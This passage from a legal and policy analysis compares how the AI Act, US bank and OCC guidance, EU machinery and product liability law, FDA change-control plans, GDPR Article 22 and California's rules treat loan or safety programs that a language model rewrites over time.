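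Akhtyamov also compared the gated loop with an engineer who installs the correct screen 2,000 alerts after the rule changes. With a medium rise in the threshold, the loop made 82 more errors than an instant perfect update, while the engineer's delay led to 295 more. At the highest severity of the effective-stake change, the engineer did better, with 408 extra errors compared with the loop's 500. Akhtyamov chose the length of the delay, so these figures show that speed can be valuable but not that version C would outperform version B.

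#### Where the gate blocked correct changes

While the stored cases still had the old answers, the gate rejected even the exactly correct screen, a total of 470 times. The gate can work only after someone applies the new rule to the stored cases, and if that person encodes the rule wrongly, the system will adapt to the wrong rule.

The gate's 0.5% tolerance for correct answers turned wrong caused the other failure. Akhtyamov flipped 2% of the screen's answers at random to imitate errors in operation. When the right repair changed the result in many cases, this noise alone turned more than 0.5% of the correct answers wrong. At the highest severity of the effective-stake change, the gate therefore rejected the correct screen in five of ten runs. Doubling the tolerance to 1% fixed this in all ten runs. No harmful edits got through at either tolerance, so the experiment doesn't show how much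 the higher one weakens protection.

The lender's program has no such noise, but it has a different problem with the second condition. Repayment data give a right answer only for people who got loans, whereas a compliance rule gives one for every stored case. Suppose the lender made 10,000 loans, of which borrowers repaid 9,600. Of the 500 borrowers with debt ratios between 36% and 40%, 440 repaid and 60 defaulted. Lowering the limit to 36% would prevent 60 of the 400 defaults, which easily meets the first condition. But it would also refuse 440 of the 9,600 borrowers who repaid, or 4.6%, about nine times the tolerance.

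The gate would reject the lower limit even if it made the lender better off. If one default costs as much as eight repaid loans earn, the lower limit saves as much as 480 good loans earn by avoiding 60 defaults, and gives up only 440 good loans. Akhtyamov's gate therefore suits rewrites that carry out a new written rule. A generator that learns from repayments needs an admission test that weighs the two kinds of error against each other, and the lender would have to set and justify those weights in its first assessment.

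The evidence has other limits. Akhtyamov worked alone with synthetic data, and no supervisory authority has reviewed his design. Neither the screen nor the random search that proposed edits was a language model, and the library already contained the correct replacement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a weak admission test can do great harm, but not that a language model would find the right change. The data also had no characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, so a discriminatory edit could have passed unnoticed.

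### How much a lender can describe in advance

Akhtyamov argues that a fixed list of edits, a fixed library and a fixed admission rule make changes "pre-determinable" under Article 43(4), because the provider can put all three in the technical documentation before release. This is convincing for his own screen, because a provider could test every possible version of it. The two ownership checks, the library's seven thresholds and the 32 combinations of the five kinds of match make only 448 possible screens (2 × 7 × 32), and small edits can reach only a few thresholds beyond those seven.

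The lender could do the same if its program had only a few adjustable numbers. But ten limits with nine possible values each would give about 3.5 billion possible programs, too many to assess one by one. The lender would have to assess the permitted ranges and the admission test instead. Article 43(4) should allow this. A provider that retrains a model periodically can't list the future weights in advance, so an exemption that required the exact result would be useless for the learning systems it is meant to cover. The lender should still look for the worst program that its ranges and test would allow, and show that even this one complies. Later widening a range or relaxing the test would itself be an unplanned change.

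Free-text code is much harder to describe. A description such as "any program of up to 200 lines" excludes almost nothing, so the admission test would be the only real limit, and a test detects only the problems it measures. Akhtyamov expects free-text edits to cause more kinds of damage than the edits on his list, and would limit the length of the text and the number of rules. In his simulation, the screen's description never exceeded 253 characters. Ferrario is more sceptical about advance description in general, and calls anticipating every permissible change "practically untenable", especially with generative AI.

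The lender doesn't have to anticipate every program, however, if it can state what no future program may do. It could let the model write freely but have software check that each program uses only the four listed facts about the applicant, contacts no outside service and stays under 300 lines. It could also require that an extra missed payment never turns a refusal into an approval, and that the program never refuses an applicant with a debt ratio below 30%, no missed payments and at least a year in the job. Because there are only about 1.6 million possible applicants, software can test the last two conditions on every one.

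Such prohibitions are less certain than a numerical range to count as determining the changes in advance, because two programs can both obey them and still treat the same applicant differently. The lender's case would be stronger if it also capped the share of possible applicants whose answer may differ from the one the originally assessed program gives. A lender that sets no such limits and lets a model write any code that passes a profitability test has foreseen that its program will change, but not how. If the limits were in place, a program that used postcodes would fail the check automatically, and the lender would need a new assessment before adding postcodes to the list.

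## How other laws draw the line

Laws that might cover a program like the lender's define what they regulate in three main ways. A definition by technique depends on how the software was made, for example with statistics or machine learning. A definition by behaviour depends on whether the software changes itself after release, and a definition by function depends on what it decides, such as who gets a loan. The AI Act combines all three: a system must infer, it may adapt, and the heaviest duties apply only to certain uses. Other laws rely mainly on one, which makes it easier to see how each kind of definition applies to versions A to D.

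### Technique: American guidance on bank models

Suppose the lender were a large American bank. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their guidance on "model risk", the risk of loss from relying on a faulty quantitative model. The regulators were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old guidance dated from 2011, and that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models.

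The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce quantitative estimates from input data. The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind people do in spreadsheets. It also excludes deterministic rule-based software, unless such theory underpins the software's "design or use". The 2011 definition did not require a model to be complex. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, thinks the regulators narrowed the definition to cover fewer systems.

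#### Whether the loan rules are a model

The lender's rules therefore don't fall outside the guidance just because they are deterministic. If the generator derived the 36% limit from repayment data, statistics underpin the program's design. The same is true if an analyst worked out the limit from default rates and wrote it into a policy that the generator turned into code. It doesn't matter whether a person or a language model typed the rule.

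The rest of the definition gives the bank a better argument. A model must be complex, which the regulators don't define, and a program of 200 readable lines may not qualify. A model must also produce quantitative estimates, whereas the lender's program only accepts or refuses applicants. A program that estimates each applicant's chance of default and refuses anyone above 5% clearly produces an estimate, but one that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 36% of income arguably doesn't, even if both refuse nearly the same people. A bank could therefore replace its scoring model with a set of cut-offs that imitate it and claim it no longer has a model.

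#### Whether both parts can escape

In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are new and changing fast. The exclusion covers the language model, but it doesn't extend to a program just because the model wrote it. The program falls outside the guidance only if it is too simple to count as a model or produces no estimate.

In versions B and C, the generator and the program could each fall outside this American guidance for different reasons, although together they learn from repayments which borrowers to refuse, much as a statistical credit model does. An examiner might argue that the two form one "system" under the definition, and that this system applies statistical theory, but the argument is weak because it would bring a generative model back into a text that expressly excludes it. Version D is the most clearly an AI system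 in Europe, yet it is the version this guidance is least likely to cover. It probably falls outside entirely, because a generative model runs for every applicant.

#### What the escape is worth

Version C would fit the guidance badly even if the guidance covered it. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, and how often they revalidate it depends partly on how often and how much it changes. They also need "effective challenge", the regulators' term for critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get the model changed. An automated admission test can't provide that. Experts could challenge the generator, the test and the range of permitted rules once a year, but they wouldn't review each month's program before it went live.

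But a bank gains little by falling outside the guidance. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The footnote that excludes generative AI adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk.

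### The American follow-up

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request imposes no duties. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that it was still only planned on 12 June. By then, examiners were already asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and to say whether they could shut a system off. The FDIC has published a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on how the agency examines banks' information technology. The law firms' accounts from November give no indication that the joint request has appeared.

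Akhtyamov considers the April exclusion a gap, because it left American banks without a supervisory template for controlling changes in agentic systems. The OCC (2026) filled part of that gap on 4 November, when it issued a framework for its examiners. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as federal agencies now do under an executive order.

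The OCC's approach is close to a definition by function. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. A 200-line program that grants loans is much more like the rules-based agent.

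Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors examiners may use to place a system in one of four tiers: the consequences of its decisions, reversibility, impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Versions C and D belong in the top tier if examiners treat the generator and its code as one use of AI. Version B probably does too, because the officer approves the rules but the program decides each application alone.

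Two of the OCC's points apply to regenerated code. The first, as Steptoe reports, is that validating a system once may not be enough when new models, new prompts or a supplier's modifications change its behaviour. The second is that human review must be substantive. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. An officer with under four minutes to review each hourly rewrite would lack the necessary capacity.

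Technique still matters at the entrance, though. If a programmer had written the 200 lines by hand, the bank might have neither a "model" under the April guidance nor AI under the November framework. The framework also creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. (The OCC wrote it with the help of AI and notes that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text, which is the procedure in version B.)

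### Behaviour: machines that change themselves

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It doesn't cover loans, but a manufacturer could use the lender's design in a machine. Suppose a factory robot has a 200-line program that stops its arm when a worker comes within a certain distance. Every month a language model reads the log of stops and near misses, then rewrites the distances.

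Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists the machinery that a notified body, an outside assessor, must check. The list includes safety components, and systems embedded in machinery, if they ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Unlike the lender under the AI Act, a manufacturer of anything on this list can't rely on its own assessment.

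Version A of the robot's program doesn't evolve, so this entry doesn't cover it, even though a language model wrote it. The entry probably does cover Version C, because its stopping distances change based on operating data and the language model that changes them is a product of machine learning. The manufacturer could object that the program contains no machine learning, or that the generator runs on a distant server and isn't embedded in the robot. Both objections depend on where the system ends, which is also the problem with the lender's generator.

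In version B, the robot's behaviour changes only when an engineer installs a new program, so "self-evolving" is a poor description if the engineer really decides. Version D is harder to classify because "evolving" suggests development over time, and the robot would get new code each time someone approached but might learn nothing from one approach to the next.

The entry depends on technique as well as behaviour, because it covers only self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". A robot could instead adjust its stopping distances by random search, as Akhtyamov's simulated screen did with its rules. It would be as self-evolving as version C and no less dangerous, but its manufacturer could argue that random search isn't machine learning and that no notified body needs to check the robot.

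The regulation's general safety requirements, in Annex III, avoid much of this problem. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. The machine must also log each version of safety software uploaded after its release and keep the record for five years after the upload. For the robot in version C, the manufacturer could fix a minimum stopping distance of one metre and let the generator choose any value above it.

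### Plans for changes to medical devices

American medical device law has the most developed procedure for changes that a manufacturer expects. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

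A hospital monitor might run a 200-line program that alerts a nurse to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when a patient's heart rate exceeds 110 beats a minute and temperature exceeds 38°C. The manufacturer wants a generator to revise these limits as the hospitals' records accumulate. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer's plan has three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It might say that the heart-rate limit can move between 100 and 120. It also says whether people or software will put each change into effect, and whether all devices will receive the same version.
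2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make each change safely. It covers the collection of data and the separation of test data from the rest, the method of producing a new version, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for installing the version, informing users and monitoring the results.
3. The impact assessment compares the changed device with the original. It weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of several changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

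The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that follows the plan. If a new version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the generator produces a change that the plan doesn't describe, such as using the patient's age, the manufacturer must follow the ordinary rules on modifications.

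Those rules don't depend on who or what wrote the code. Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Moving the heart-rate limit to 105 raises the same issue whether a programmer or a language model does it. Section 515C isn't limited to AI either, so the manufacturer could seek a plan even if the FDA didn't regard the fixed rules as AI-enabled software.

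The plan's contents still depend on who or what writes the changes. If a language model writes them, the protocol has to describe how the model receives data and what happens when its supplier replaces it, because a different model might propose different rules from the same records. Free-text rewriting is also hard to include, because the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and "the model will improve the program" is too vague to qualify. The ranges and prohibitions that would help the lender under Article 43(4) of the AI Act would help here too.

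The FDA's plan also deals with copies that become different from one another. Ferrario observes that the AI Act largely leaves this problem to rules for particular sectors. Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer that wants each hospital's monitor to learn from that hospital's patients has to say so in advance and explain how it will test the local versions.

Versions B and C can both follow a plan, since a plan may cover changes made by people or by software. Version D fits poorly because the monitor would have no lasting program to modify. The manufacturer would do better to treat the generator as the device and each program as its output, and to ask the FDA to authorise the generator from the start. The manufacturer would then have to show that programs not yet written will be safe, which is much harder than testing limits between 100 and 120.

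### Function: what the software decides

#### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The article doesn't mention AI, learning or inference. The recital that explains Article 22 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

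The Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit scores in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If so, Article 22 might not have protected her from either company, because SCHUFA had decided nothing and a bank employee might have formally signed the refusal. The Court closed that gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include an influential score.

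All four of the lender's versions make decisions by automated processing alone, as would a program written by hand in 1995. The officer's approval of the rules in version B might keep it outside the AI Act, but it has no effect under Article 22, because no person considers the individual applicants those rules refuse. Conversely, the lender could fall outside Article 22 even while running version D if an employee seriously reviewed each refusal and could overturn it.

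Although the lender's system is covered, the lender may still use it to make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, but the article would still apply based on whether a decision is automated, whatever technique is used.

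Regeneration matters more when an applicant asks for reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22, the Court held in February 2025 that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. The lender must therefore know which month's program refused the applicant, and in version D it needs the program it wrote for that person. If it has overwritten March's code with April's, it can't reliably explain a March refusal.

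#### California's rules

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" that took effect on 1 January 2026. The rules cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Businesses already using this technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it. Significant decisions include those that provide or deny lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

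The definition covers very simple software. It excludes calculators and spreadsheets only if they don't replace human decisions. A landlord who lets a spreadsheet reject every applicant with an income below three times the rent is using automated decision-making technology, whether or not a language model wrote the formula.

The landlord can avoid the rules by involving a person, but only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble the ones that would make the officer's approval meaningful in version B. But they apply to the decision about each tenant, so approving the spreadsheet's formula each month would not satisfy them.

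Businesses covered by the rules must give notice before they use the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a human. They must also assess the risks and update the assessment within 45 days of a material change. A monthly rewrite that makes wrongful refusals more likely could count as a material change.

The lender is largely exempt from these duties because California's privacy statute doesn't apply to personal information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already covers. That information includes most of what consumers put in a loan application. A definition by function can therefore include lending and still miss most lenders, because the statute separately limits which data it covers.

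### Liability for later versions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It treats all software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so an injured person doesn't have to show that a program is AI. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

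The directive doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of definition, because its treatment of later changes depends on who controls them. Suppose the hospital monitor would have raised an alert under March's program but does not under April's, and a patient is harmed. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update. Control includes authorising someone else's update and merely being able to supply updates.

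The manufacturer is therefore responsible for April's rule in both version B and version C. It can't blame the language model, since it set up the process that installed the model's work, and an engineer's approval doesn't shift that responsibility. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. In version A, the manufacturer also loses the defence if the old limits become dangerous and it could have supplied an update needed to keep the product safe but didn't.

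A rewrite can also restart the time limit for claims. Claims normally expire ten years after the manufacturer released the product, but a substantially modified product counts as newly released. According to the directive's recitals, continuous learning can cause such a modification. A large enough rewrite in 2027 might therefore bring a monitor on sale since 2025 under the new directive, much as a rewrite could end the lender's transitional protection under the AI Act.

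The directive doesn't help the borrower who was refused a loan, because purely financial loss and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data.

### The four versions compared

The table places each version in the sector the law covers: a bank, a robot, a hospital monitor or a business that makes decisions about consumers. "Settled" means the text leaves little room for dispute, not that a court has ruled.

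| Regime | One-off generation (A) | Reviewed regeneration (B) | Automatic regeneration (C) | Per-request generation (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Arguable: depends on theory, complexity and estimates | Arguable for the program; settled that the generator is outside | Arguable for the program; settled that the generator is outside | Arguable: probably outside |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Arguable: the AI may be only a drafting tool | Arguable: probably inside | Arguable: very probably inside | Settled: inside |
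| Machinery Regulation, entry on self-evolving behaviour | Settled: outside | Arguable: outside if the engineer really decides | Arguable: probably inside | Arguable: new code, but perhaps no learning |
| FDA rules on device changes | Settled: apply when people change the program | Settled: apply to each new version | Settled that they apply; arguable how much free-text rewriting a plan can cover | Arguable: each program may be a change or an output |
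| GDPR, Article 22 | Settled: inside | Settled: inside | Settled: inside | Settled: inside |
| California's rules, where the data isn't exempt | Settled: inside | Settled: inside | Settled: inside | Settled: inside |
| Product Liability Directive | Settled: inside | Settled: inside, including later versions | Settled: inside, including later versions | Settled for the system; arguable whether each program is an update |

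### What each kind of definition gets wrong

The arguable cells are mostly in the regimes that define coverage by technique or self-change, and the two regimes based purely on function have none. Coverage under those two is certain but broad. Article 22 and California's rules apply to a landlord's spreadsheet as readily as to a bank's learning system, so lawmakers must either keep the duties light or impose heavy ones on very simple tools. The duties also mostly concern individual decisions, so a lender that gives notice, explains refusals and offers a human appeal can comply with Article 22 without ever testing April's program before it replaces March's.

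A definition by technique can limit costly work, such as independent validation by experts, to the software that needs it. Statistical models need it because they fail in ways that users can't easily see, while a payroll program doesn't. But companies choose their techniques, and a language model makes it easy to switch. If a bank can turn a scoring model into a chain of cut-offs in a few minutes, it can change which rules apply while refusing nearly the same applicants. Such definitions also go out of date quickly. The American regulators left generative AI out of the April guidance because it was changing too fast, and less than seven months later the OCC issued a framework mainly about it.

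Drawing the line by behaviour comes closest to capturing what is new about versions B and C. It exempts the program that never changes and focuses on the process that changes the others. But somebody has to decide what counts as self-change, and the hard cases are the ones that have already troubled the lender: the officer who signs without reading, the generator on another company's server, and the rewrite that only makes code faster. This approach also misses a version A program that discriminates from its first day, although applicants gain nothing from the program staying the same.

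A law could use function to decide which software it covers, and behaviour to decide what the software's owner must do after release. It would cover the lender's program because the program decides on loans. Version A would need one assessment, while version C would also need limits on future rewrites and a test of each rewrite. The FDA's system already works much like this. A product's intended use makes it a medical device, and the rules on changes apply no matter who wrote the code. But that system depends on the agency examining the manufacturer's plan before release. Under the AI Act, no outside body does this for credit scoring, so a lender would set the limits for its own generator and judge whether they were strict enough.
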